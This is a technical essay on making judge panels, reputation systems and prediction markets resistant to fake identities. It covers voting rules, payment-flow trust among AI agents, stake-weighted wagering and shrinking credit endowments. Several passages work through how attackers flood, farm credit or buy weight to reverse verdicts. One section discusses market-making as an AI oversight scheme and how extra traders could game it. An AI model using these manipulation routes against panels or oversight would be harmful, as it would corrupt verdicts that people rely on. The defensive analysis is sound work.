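The results so far concern how judges acquire scores, but there is a separate limit on what a vote can achieve when anyone can cast extra ballots. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considers rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting additional votes or by staying away. Every such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a fair coin between them if the voters disagree.

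With two options, a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice or abstain can only follow a unanimous vote or, if voters disagree, toss a coin, perhaps with some extra randomness. In a vote between "safe" and "unsafe", if a second vote for "safe" raised its chance of winning, a supporter would cast that vote under another name. If it lowered the chance, an honest second supporter would do better to abstain. So once "safe" has one vote, further votes for it can't change its chance of winning, and the same is true of "unsafe". A vote of 100 to 1 must therefore be settled the same way as a vote of 1 to 1, and a rule that treats both options alike can settle that only with a coin toss.

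Limiting what cheats can do doesn't help much. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) assume that a cheat can only repeat their own vote. Even then, no deterministic rule that treats the options alike satisfies both false-name-proofness and participation.

A panel with credit is slightly better off because an attacker can't vote with a veteran's key, but the same argument still applies to identities without a record. If newcomers must never gain by using a second identity or by abstaining, then once the veterans have voted, the verdict can depend on whether any newcomer supports each side, but not on how many do. A designer who wants fifty independent newcomers to count for more than one must either tolerate some gain from flooding or make identities costly.

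Even a small cost per extra identity can make a Sybil-proof vote much more decisive. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies votes between two options in which each voter's first vote is free and every extra vote costs c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have at least one vote, the best rule gives the leading option a winning probability of 1/2 plus c times its lead, up to 1. If a verdict is worth $1,000 to an attacker and an extra identity costs $1, then c is 0.001. A lead of 100 votes wins 60% of the time, and a lead of 500 always wins. Each extra vote raises the attacker's expected winnings by at most the $1 it costs.

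Large electorates usually produce large leads, so the probability that the majority gets its way approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This result assumes that cheats act alone. If supporters of one option can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule must follow the majority much less reliably. With c = 0.1 and each voter having between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the best rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Some wagering rules avoid the problem by tying weight to the money staked, since splitting a stake between two identities doesn't increase the total.

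### Anduin: ratings from real payments

Two systems from 2026 apply maximum flow to markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to recommend providers. Its data come from x402, a payment system for software agents, and cover 66 million payments worth a total of $6.1 million between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

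A buyer's ratings start from the providers that buyer already pays. Trust then flows through those providers' other customers to the other providers these customers pay. To pass on trust, a Sybil has to spend real money with an honest provider, whereas payments between the attacker's own accounts cost only transaction fees. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars with honest providers can't give their own provider a score above m, however many identities they use.

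The paper compares a strict version with looser ones. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4, and two other customers have paid both P and an unfamiliar provider Q. One customer paid each provider $8, and the other paid each $1. Strict maximum flow gives Q a score of 4, because no score can exceed the buyer's own spending. An amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who have paid both providers, giving Q a score of 8. The strict version has the stronger guarantee but ranks providers poorly. It produced ties for 78% of buyers and never ranked the right provider first for more than 5.4% of them.

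Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider they hadn't used before, checking whether the system would have ranked that provider first. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to rank first for all 813.

| Method | Right provider ranked first | Cost of taking first place with every buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 (526% of the buyers' spending) |
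| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 (0.9%) |
| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 (20%) |

Collaborative filtering counts how many of the buyer's fellow customers also pay a provider. Anduin matches its accuracy almost exactly and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6% and its 20% attack cost come from different ways of weighting payments, so the table gives the accuracy that belongs with that cost. Counting customers looks very secure only for first place, where the attacker has to beat one extremely popular provider, while getting into the top 25 costs $310.

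The 20% figure is also an average, and some targets cost much less. Taking first place with the largest buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent, and getting into every buyer's top 25 under the amplified version costs $554. The attacker's real loss may be even smaller, because the honest providers presumably deliver the services that the attacker's accounts pay for.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already pays, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. A provider that serves customers well for six months and then starts cheating violates both assumptions.

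### AgentValve: a cap on what Sybils can take

*AgentValve* limits payments instead of ranking providers. Each trust link has a capacity measured in money, and a payment goes through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough spare capacity. The system then reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the transaction. A good report releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller with capacity equal to the payment, while a bad report destroys the reserved capacity.

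The reservations make all of an attacker's identities draw on the same capacity, which solves the problem of adding up scores. If honest agents have two links to an attacker's side with a capacity of 10 each, they can have at most 20 at risk at any moment. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, this exposure stayed at its limit. Under two simpler policies, which set payment limits by the number or value of good reports, exposure grew in proportion to the number of Sybils.

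The limit applies at any given moment and does not cap total losses over time. An attacker can increase the capacity of the links leading to them by delivering good service and collecting good reports. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the capacity and the attacker can use it again. AgentValve also assumes that its starting agents, called TrustRoots, are honest.

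### What honest newcomers lose

Both systems keep Sybils out by giving no credit to identities without links, which also excludes many honest newcomers. Anduin can't rate a new provider until one of the buyer's fellow customers has paid it, and it can't recommend anything to a buyer with no payment history. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, but this brings back the human curation that Anduin was supposed to replace. AgentValve lets a new provider buy its first link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a provider that wants to use that link to accept $50 at a time must first pay $50.

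A sparse network can block established participants' payments too. On a graph of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of AgentValve's sampled payments failed because the network had too little capacity between buyer and seller, whatever the route. Limits on the length and number of routes blocked others, and even the loosest limits tested let only half of the payments through. On denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded once the system could split them across several routes.

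A panel built this way would start from judges whom the operator has already tested. A new judge, however accurate, would have no weight in a verdict without an endorsement from them. Influence limits can reduce this disadvantage by letting newcomers affect results a little at first, then more as they prove useful.

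## Weighting by stake or wealth, where splitting an identity gains nothing

A panel can also admit strangers without endorsements if each of them puts something of value at risk. If a judge's weight is the number of tokens the judge stakes on a verdict, a party that spreads ten tokens over a thousand identities still has a total weight of ten. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result relied on an attacker who could copy the whole panel for free, but here the attacker would have to match every other judge's stake.

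### The weighted-score rule

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a betting rule around this idea. Each judge reports a probability and stakes m tokens. Once the outcome is known, each judge gets a score s between 0 and 1, and gains

m × (s − S),

where S is the average score of all the judges, weighted by stake. A negative result is a loss. Gains and losses cancel out, so the operator pays nothing.

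One suitable score is 1 − (x − p)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A judge who believes the probability is q but reports p has an expected score of 1 − q(1−q) − (p−q)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q, so the judge gets the highest expected score by honestly reporting q.

Suppose one judge stakes 10 tokens and scores 0.9, while another stakes 30 and scores 0.5. Forecasts of about 68% and 29% for an event that happened would earn these scores. The weighted average is (9 + 15)/40, or 0.6. The first judge gains 10 × 0.3 = 3 tokens, and the second loses 30 × 0.1 = 3 tokens.

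If the second judge divides the 30 tokens among thirty identities that all give the same forecast, the average is still 0.6, because it depends only on how many tokens back each forecast. Each identity loses 0.1 tokens, 3 in total as before, and the first judge still gains 3. Lambert and colleagues show that a group's expected winnings are highest when every member reports honestly, so giving the identities different forecasts doesn't help either.

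They also prove that, if payouts vary smoothly with the forecasts, only weighted-score rules have all the properties they want: balancing the budget, treating all identities alike, rewarding honesty, paying a judge less when a rival improves, and keeping payouts unaffected by splitting. The designer can still choose the score.

Weighting by stake is essential, because without it a judge can gain by splitting into several identities. An earlier rule by Kilgour and Gerchak gives each judge their own score minus the average of everyone else's, with the same liability for every identity. Against ten opponents who score 0.5, a judge who scores 0.9 gains 0.4 under one name. Under ten names, the judge gains about 0.21 with each, or 2.1 in total. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), by Lambert, Langford and colleagues, adds that schemes in which nobody can lose also encourage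 Sybils. If entering can bring a reward but never a loss, participants have reason to enter as often as possible.

### Profit without knowledge

Sybil-proofness doesn't guarantee that tokens flow to the best judges. Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when other participants disagree, a participant can guarantee a profit under the weighted-score rule by betting on a forecast between theirs.

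Suppose judges A and B each stake 10 tokens, with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. Judge C knows nothing about the question but stakes 10 tokens on a forecast of 0.5. If the event happens, the scores are 0.36, 0.96 and 0.75, which average 0.69, so C gains 0.6 tokens. If it doesn't happen, A and B swap scores and C gains the same amount. C has to predict roughly what the others will report, which may be easy with familiar judges. An attacker could build up tokens this way on routine questions, then stake them on a verdict they want to influence.

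Sybil-proofness does not guarantee honesty either. The parimutuel consensus mechanism, in which a proxy places each participant's bets in response to everyone else's, is also unaffected by identity splitting. But Freeman and Pennock note in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that participants can profit from misreporting their beliefs.

Changing the weighted-score rule can easily make splitting an identity profitable again. Lambert and colleagues describe a variant that uses some judges' forecasts to calibrate the scores of others. It still rewards honest forecasts and balances its budget, but it is no longer Sybil-proof.

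Under the original rule, judges who expect to beat the average should stake as much as they can, and all others should stake nothing. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule intended to make each language model's stake reflect the size of its expected advantage. The rule compares a model's score with the average of the other models only, then deducts c × m², where m is the model's stake and c is a constant. The best stake is then the expected advantage divided by 2c.

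The experiment tested the rule on copies of one medical model answering questions about research papers. For each question, one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract and the others saw nothing. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 71.7% with four copies to 66.2% with twelve, because the uninformed copies outweighed the informed one. With learned stakes, accuracy was about 87% with either four or eight copies, nearly the same as for a single copy that always sees the abstract.

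The stakes worked less well on a synthetic forecasting test. As the number of copies rose from four to twelve, the forecasts' average distance from the correct probabilities grew from 9 to 24 points, while under equal weights it grew from 33 to 41 points. This is probably because each uninformed copy still stakes a little, and these stakes add up.

Each of these copies was trying to earn a profit under a single name. A party can do better by splitting its stake across several names, because the charge that makes stakes informative grows with the square of each name's stake and so rewards flooding. Suppose c = 0.5, the other judges stake 2 tokens in total, and a party expects to outscore them by 0.2. Under one name, the party's best stake is 0.2 tokens, for an expected gain of 0.02 and 9% of the weight. Under ten names with 0.1 tokens each, its expected gain is about 0.088, and it holds a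 third of the weight.

### Markets of Kelly bettors

Wealth protects the betting market from the first section in the same way. In the earlier example, judge A had 60 tokens and a forecast of 0.9, judge B had 40 tokens and a forecast of 0.4, and the price was 0.70. If B splits the 40 tokens among forty identities, the price is still 0.70. When the code change proves safe, each identity's token shrinks by the same factor as before, 0.4/0.70, to 0.57. B then has about 23 tokens in total, the same as under one name.

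Beygelzimer and colleagues show that these transfers follow Bayes' law, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A's 60% of the wealth acts as a 60% prior probability that A is the judge to trust. A's probability for the outcome was 0.9 and the market's was 0.7, so the updated probability is 0.6 × 0.9/0.7, or 77%, which is also A's new share of the wealth. Splitting B into forty identities divides B's prior probability among them without changing the total.

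An attack on such a market can be expensive. Suppose honest traders hold 75 tokens and give a code change a 0.1 probability of being safe. An attacker who bets everything on "safe" needs more than 60 tokens to push the price above 0.5, whether those tokens are in one account or sixty. If the change is unsafe, the attacker loses all of them to the honest traders. Under the weighted-score rule, an attacker who did the same with 60 tokens would lose 33 of them. By contrast, one wrong verdict lowered the veteran's reputation score in the first section only from 0.90 to 0.857.

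The penalty deters an attacker only if the verdict is worth less to them than the tokens they would lose. It also depends on someone outside the market eventually establishing what happened.

The market is easier to attack if honest traders bet cautiously, and they have good reason to. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested bets made at market prices using language models' forecasts. The Kelly formula sizes each bet as if any difference between the model's forecast and the market's were a real advantage, so a model that overestimates its advantage bets far too much. Kelly betting lost the entire bankroll for many of the models.

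Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader's influence on the price is proportional to their wealth times that fraction. If honest traders hold 80% of the wealth and bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, an attacker who holds the other 20% and bets the full amount has 0.20/(0.20 + 0.16), or 56%, of the influence.

### Why free tokens reopen the door

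Splitting wealth across identities brings no advantage because the total stays the same, but this protection disappears if the operator gives tokens to every new identity. Suppose existing participants hold 100 tokens in total and each newcomer receives one. A party that registers 100 identities then holds half the tokens without having made any correct forecasts.

Some market designs give each new agent an allowance. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes an AI system made of many small programs that bid for the right to act. The system adds these programs one at a time and gives each some starting wealth. This is fairly safe when one designer controls which programs enter, but an open panel that did the same would give people more wealth for each identity they created.

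A Kelly market does limit the damage from a one-off handout. The veterans' combined wealth grows and shrinks like that of a single trader, so the loss bound from the first section applies to them as a group. If the newcomers start with half the wealth, the market's total logarithmic loss over all later questions is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than it would have been with the veterans alone. With 900 newcomers, the limit is ln 10 (about 2.3).

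That is a strong guarantee for average accuracy, but an attacker can concentrate the whole loss on one question. If the veterans give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the flood bets everything on the wrong one, the market's probability for the right answer drops to 0.45. The attacker reverses the verdict but uses up the entire allowance of 0.69 and loses every token. Fresh identities with fresh grants could repeat the attack the next day, but getting back to 0.45 would take 200 of them, because the veterans now also hold the 100 tokens the flood lost. So both the size of the grant and the total handed out matter.

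### Agreement counts for nothing

The feature that protects a Kelly market from splitting also makes it waste information. Suppose ten judges with equal wealth examine independent evidence on an evenly balanced question, and each concludes that the answer is "yes" with probability 0.8. Each piece of evidence favours "yes" by four to one, so together they favour it by more than a million to one (4^10). The market price is still only 0.8, as it would be for one judge with ten identities.

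Real traders may revise their forecasts when they see the price, which would recover some of the lost information, but they would need to know whether the other traders' evidence is independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that a market of 1,000 agents running the same model is equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models made the agents' errors much less similar.

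### Market making as a way to oversee AI

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a method for overseeing AI that uses market terms but lacks a market's protection against flooding. One model, the market maker, predicts what a human will think of a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the trader, looks for an argument that would move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker then makes a new prediction, and the exchange continues until no further argument changes the prediction.

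Ideally, a misleading argument won't last, since the trader can profit in the next round by exposing it. But the human may still settle on a wrong answer. Holmes built a small version with openly available models in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, but left out the training steps and didn't evaluate how well the method works.

*From Competition to Coordination* tested a simplified version without the human. The same language model played both the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader then argued for the largest possible change. The exchange stopped once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten judgments. The experiment covered sixteen models. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answers to its final ones.

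| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results for individual models differed widely from the averages. On the justice questions, a mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points, while the smaller of two open GPT models lost nearly 3. Some of the improvement may come from having several more attempts at the question, because the baseline was the model's first answer. However, market making beat debate between models by up to 8 points.

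The experiment provides no evidence about flooding, because each market had a single trader and the paper assumes that both participants act in good faith. The results on splitting don't apply either, because the trader has no wealth and influences the outcome only through its arguments. A party with ten traders in such a market might get ten times as many chances to argue, and no one would lose staked tokens if the arguments were false.

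### When weight is for sale

In a closed market, wealth is a record of accuracy, because traders can gain tokens only from other traders. Once people can bring in money from outside, wealth also reflects how much they can afford to spend. An attacker who wants half the weight in a market with 100 honest tokens needs another 100, which carry the same weight whether the attacker earned or bought them. Under stake weighting, an attacker's influence therefore depends on how much money they have rather than how many identities they can create. This is still an improvement when identities are almost free, but it doesn't stop a rich attacker.

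A dispute on the prediction site Polymarket in March 2025 illustrates the problem. A contract with about $7 million in bets asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to holders of a token called UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked. They settled the contract as "yes", although the two countries hadn't signed a deal. According to press reports, one holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its guidance but refused refunds.

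The holder gained no extra power by using three accounts, since the same tokens in one account would have counted just as much. The rule resisted splitting, but it didn't protect against a holder with so many tokens. Some traders said the vote was manipulated, while others thought large holders had merely followed the expected majority. Either explanation is plausible, because UMA rewards voters who match the final result and fines those who don't. Under both explanations, votes were judged against the voters' own decision, which is the circularity that Johnson concedes in reputation scores.

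Stakes can also become concentrated even if nobody buys tokens or misbehaves. Suppose two judges start with 50 tokens each in a Kelly market, and 40 of the next 50 events happen. If one judge always forecasts 0.8 and the other always forecasts 0.6, the first ends up with 99% of the tokens. This weighting is sensible if future questions resemble those 50, but it makes the panel depend on one judge. Anyone who steals that judge's key controls the verdicts. The judge could also forecast badly on a new type of question, and the other judge would have too little weight to correct the error.

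Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for running AI models, has a similar problem. Its validators score the models' work, and each validator's scores are weighted by the tokens staked with it. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined the 64 sections of the network that were active at the time and found that both stakes and rewards were highly concentrated. Rewards also depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work. As one remedy, they suggest capping stakes at the 88th percentile, so that a majority attack would need more participants. But like the reputation caps discussed earlier, this cap rewards anyone who splits a large stake between two wallets.

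## Setting the credit a newcomer starts with

Most of the designs above set how much credit a new identity gets before its owner has shown any accuracy, whether as a minimum weight, a starting score of 1/2 or a free token. This starting credit largely determines what a flood can achieve, because a party's initial influence is the sum of the credit its identities receive. Setting it to zero would also shut out honest newcomers, so the designer needs an amount small enough that a thousand Sybils do little harm but large enough for an accurate judge to build on.

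### Limiting harm to past help

Recommender systems met this problem early, because sellers could create accounts to praise their own products. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a solution they published in 2007, called the Influence Limiter. The system predicts how much one user will like an item, updates the prediction as other people's ratings come in, and checks it once that user has rated the item. On a panel, the prediction could be the probability that a code change is safe, with a later test in place of the user's rating. The method has four steps:

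1. Record the panel's prediction just before and just after a judge's verdict.
2. When the test result arrives, calculate the error of both predictions. A reduction in error counts as help from that judge, and an increase counts as harm.
3. Keep a running total of the judge's help minus harm.
4. On the next question, scale down the judge's influence until the worst harm it could do is no more than that total plus a small allowance, c/n.

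The allowance c/n is the endowment. Suppose c = 1 and n = 1,000, so a newcomer starts with 0.001. The system measures error as the squared distance from the truth. The panel puts the probability that a change is safe at 0.5, and without a limit the newcomer's verdict would move it to 0.9. If the change were unsafe, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, a harm of 0.56. That is far above the allowance, so the system moves the prediction only to 0.501. If the change proves safe, the newcomer has reduced the error by about 0.001, and the limit roughly doubles. On a run of similar questions, the limit keeps growing at close to that rate, and after eleven correct verdicts the newcomer can move the prediction to 0.9.

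Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c of total immediate damage across all items. The Influence Limiter achieves this by capping each identity's net harm at c/n. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the other raters are honest. An attacker also can't create credit by having one fake identity worsen a prediction and another correct it, because the first loses exactly as much credit as the second gains.

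With squared error, c = 1 is the damage done by turning one prediction from completely right to completely wrong. A thousand new identities could still reverse one verdict, which would use up their allowance. If even one reversal is unacceptable, the designer has to choose a smaller c.

Because the definition also counts net damage, it permits credit farming, in which an identity builds up credit on trivial changes and uses it on a dangerous one. After eleven correct verdicts on trivial changes, an identity has a limit of about 0.79, which is enough to move the prediction for a dangerous change from 0.5 to 0.9. The system would still count that identity as having done more good than harm. A designer could fix this by multiplying each error by the stakes of the change. If the dangerous change mattered a hundred times as much as the trivial ones, the same identity could move its prediction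 only from 0.5 to about 0.508.

Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that the method measures only the immediate effect of a rating. In a recommender system, a false rating can also change how the algorithm interprets later, honest ratings. A panel that simply adds up its judges' verdicts avoids most of this problem, unless the judges see each other's verdicts.

### What the limit costs honest judges

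In the example, the panel makes little use of an accurate newcomer for most of the first eleven verdicts. Resnick and Sami measure this loss as the information the system discards from an honest rater, and they prove that the total over everything the person rates is at most proportional to log(n/c). With c = 1, the natural logarithm is 6.9 for a thousand identities and 13.8 for a million, so protecting against a thousand times as many Sybils only doubles the bound on the loss. The newcomer in the example would then need 21 correct verdicts instead of eleven. Lowering c also raises the bound. For a thousand identities, limiting the damage to 0.01 instead of 1 increases the logarithm from 6.9 to 11.5.

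A better algorithm can't avoid this loss. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each honest rater. The proof relies on attackers who rate at random. Among 1,000 coin-flippers, about one will be right ten times in a row by luck, so a stranger with ten correct verdicts may easily be a guesser. Among a million, nearly a thousand will get ten in a row and about one will get twenty. The more guessers there might be, the longer an expert's record has to be before the system can tell the expert from a guesser.

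Since log(n/c) keeps growing with n, a system built to withstand any number of Sybils would have to discard everything that honest raters contributed. No useful recommender can therefore guarantee such resistance when identities are free and unlimited. The designer must either assume a maximum n, which is only as reliable as whatever makes identities hard to obtain, or treat early and late arrivals differently.

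### Endowments that shrink

Suppose the kth identity to join receives 1/(k(k+1)) of all the credit the panel will ever hand out. The first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and the tenth 1/110. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel when the grants are added, so the first K entrants receive 1 − 1/(K+1) in total. All later entrants share the remaining 1/(K+1), however many there are.

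If the first 20 places go to judges the operator has tested, all later entrants together hold at most 1/21 of the credit, or 4.8%, until they outperform the others. If every entrant received equal credit instead, 900 newcomers would hold 98%. The rule is Sybil-tolerant but not Sybil-proof, because extra identities still bring some gain. The 21st entrant receives 1/462 of the credit under one name, but would receive almost 22 times as much by also filling every later place.

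How far does a small endowment hold back a good judge? In the Kelly market described earlier, each settled question multiplies a judge's holding by the judge's probability for the outcome divided by the market's. Let π be the judge's starting share. Let P be the product of the judge's probabilities for all the actual outcomes, and Q the same product for the market. The judge's share is now πP/Q. No share can exceed 1, so Q is at least πP. Taking negative logarithms gives

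market's total loss ≤ judge's total loss + ln(1/π).

This is the bound by Beygelzimer and colleagues from the first section, so a judge's endowment sets the judge's handicap. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) extends the bound to forecasters who arrive at any time. The method credits a forecaster who hasn't arrived yet with the panel's own predictions, so the comparison covers only the questions the forecaster answered. A market operator gets the same effect by keeping future grants in a reserve that doesn't bet. The bound also holds for some other measures of error, with a different constant. For squared error, the handicap term is twice as large.

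The millionth entrant's endowment is about one trillionth, so the handicap is 27.6 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). An entrant gains 0.1 nats on a question by giving the actual outcome a probability about 10.5% higher than the panel did, such as 0.77 instead of 0.70. At that gain on every question, the millionth entrant needs about 276 questions to make up the handicap. The 21st entrant has a handicap of 6.1 nats and needs about 61.

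The same formula limits the damage to the panel. The 20 tested judges start with 20/21 of the credit, so later entrants can add at most ln(21/20), or 0.049 nats, to the panel's total loss over all future questions. If the attackers concentrate all of that loss on one verdict that the tested judges would have got right with probability 0.9, they lower that probability to 0.857. In the earlier example with free tokens, the flood lowered it to 0.45. The attackers can still reverse a close verdict, because a probability of 0.52 falls to 0.495.

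Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found a limit of the same form for some recommendation algorithms. If attackers supply a fraction r of the data, the average distortion over n predictions is at most (1/n) ln(1/(1−r)). With half the data fake, the average distortion over 20 predictions is therefore at most about 0.035. They also showed that nearest-neighbour algorithms, which recommend what similar users liked and are common in commercial systems, can be highly susceptible to manipulation.

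Shrinking endowments also discourage whitewashing. If the 21st entrant loses 90% of its credit and returns under a new identity as the 1,000th, it starts with less than it abandoned. It gains by restarting only if it has lost more than 99.95% of its credit. If all endowments were equal, any entrant whose credit fell below the endowment would gain by restarting.

Two proposals from file-sharing research give every newcomer the same starting credit but choose the amount to deter whitewashing. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) sets it as high as possible without making re-registering profitable.

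*Resource allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2015) instead adjusts the starting credit according to how much whitewashing the system detects. On an open panel, an attacker could exploit this by whitewashing conspicuously to reduce the credit every honest newcomer receives.

### How steeply endowments should shrink

Mourtada and Maillard's method works with any sequence of grants, which makes it easy to compare rules. The table assumes that there are a million entrants, the first 20 honest and the rest Sybils, and that no one has yet gained or lost credit. The handicaps are in nats.

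| Grant to entrant k | Sybils' share of the credit | Handicap of entrant 10 | Handicap of entrant 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.998% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1/k | 75% | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)) | 8% | 5.3 | 20.3 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 4.8% | 4.7 | 27.6 |

The top two rules set no limit on the total credit handed out, so the Sybils' share approaches 100% as more of them join. Under the third, their share never exceeds about 10%. Mourtada and Maillard prefer grants such as 1/k to grants with a finite total, which they say generally lead to worse or less interpretable bounds. That suits their problem, where nobody creates new forecasters to gain influence. On an open panel, the finite total is the main protection, and the third rule looks like a reasonable compromise. Compared with 1/(k(k+1)), it saves the millionth entrant about 73 questions at 0.1 nats each, but roughly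 doubles what a flood can hold.

Steeper rules soon give newcomers too little credit to be useful. If each grant were half the one before, the total would still be finite, but the 40th entrant would start with about as little credit as the millionth does under 1/(k(k+1)).

None of these rules reduces the work a flood creates. Mourtada and Maillard's algorithm updates every forecaster's weight on every question, so a million Sybils with almost no influence still require a million updates per question.

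### A fixed budget for each period

Mourtada and Maillard also consider giving each period a fixed amount of credit, split equally among everyone who joins in that period. Suppose a market holds 100 tokens and the operator releases one token a day. A party that registers 100 identities on one day gets at most one token in total, whereas the flood in the previous section got 100 tokens.

A patient attacker can instead register one identity a day. If nobody else joins, the attacker collects 100 tokens over 100 days. Shrinking the budget over time reduces this gain. For example, a budget of 1/t tokens on day t cuts the total to about 5.2 tokens.

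When each day's entrants split a fixed budget, a flood mostly hurts honest judges who join that day. Someone who arrives on the same day as 99 Sybils gets a hundredth of the budget and so starts another 4.6 nats behind, which takes about 46 questions to make up at 0.1 nats each. A judge who joins the next day is unaffected unless the attacker floods that day too. If the endowment instead depends on the number of earlier entrants, a single flood sets back everyone who comes later. A budget per period is therefore better for a panel that expects honest judges to keep arriving.

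### A joint cap on unverified judges

A panel can also limit the combined weight of its unverified judges on each question. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which the website Tournesol has used since September 2023 to score YouTube videos. At the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos.

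Tournesol trusts users whose email addresses come from domains where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization's. Trusted users can vouch for others. To limit how much each new vouch reduces the trust passed on through earlier ones, the system acts as if each user had also vouched for five imaginary people. Someone who vouches for one person therefore passes on a sixth of their trust, and someone who vouches for ten passes on a fifteenth to each. These shares are then reduced by 20%. The total a user passes on is always less than the trust they hold.

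Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to have a say too. For each video, the system adds up the trust of everyone who rated it, then gives under-trusted users extra votes that together come to at most 2 votes plus 10% of that total. If 20 fully trusted users have rated a video, the limit is 4 extra votes. Four users with no trust would then get a full vote each, while 900 would get about 0.004 each. However many untrusted users rate the video, they hold at most 4 of the 24 votes, or 17%.

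The fixed allowance of 2 votes makes videos with few trusted raters easier to manipulate. With only one trusted rater, untrusted users can hold 2.1 of 3.1 votes, or 68%. Solidago limits the consequences by combining scores with a rule similar to the modified median described earlier. With Tournesol's settings, 2.1 extra votes can move a video's score by at most 0.21, which would take it from 0 to about 21 on the site's scale of −100 to 100. A panel that must approve or reject something doesn't have this protection, so it would do better to drop the fixed allowance and keep only the percentage.

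The cap treats early and late arrivals alike, but an honest newcomer has to share it with every Sybil that rates the same video. Trust also comes from email addresses and vouches, so a newcomer can't earn it by being right. The paper tests resistance to attack only on simulated users. Tournesol's figures show that the method works at a moderate scale, but they don't show that it has withstood flooding by a determined attacker.

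### Verdicts still waiting for an answer

An endowment limits harm only if an identity can't spend it twice. Suppose a newcomer with an allowance of 0.001 judges 100 code changes before the first test result arrives. If the system checks the allowance separately for each change, the newcomer could do 0.1 of harm, a hundred times the intended limit.

*Logical Induction* (2016) deals with a similar problem in a theoretical market for mathematical claims, where traders may wait a very long time for a proof.

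The paper's algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than that budget. One trader in the paper starts with $1 and buys shares in a claim whose price keeps falling. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on, so it can keep buying forever without spending more than its dollar.

The budget has to cover the largest combined loss possible across all open bets. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) requires a trade to stay within budget in every possible world that is logically consistent with what has been proved so far. If a trader bets one token on "safe" and another on "unsafe" for the same code change, only one of the bets can lose, so the budget doesn't need to cover both losses. Bets on two unrelated changes could both lose, so the budget must cover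 both.

A panel can apply the same principle by reserving part of a judge's allowance for each pending verdict and releasing it when the answer arrives, much as AgentValve reserves payment capacity. This slows honest newcomers further if answers take weeks, but without the reserve, a flood of fake identities could vote on every open question at once.

### Who pays for shrinking endowments

Rewarding early arrival creates an incentive to register before anyone else. Under the 1/(k(k+1)) rule, a party that takes the first ten places holds 10/11 (91%) of all the credit. The operator therefore has to fill the early places with tested judges before opening the panel, and should probably divide the founders' credit equally, since there is no reason for the first founder to hold half. Early identities would also be worth buying later, because a buyer would get the seller's credit without having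 shown the accuracy that earned it.

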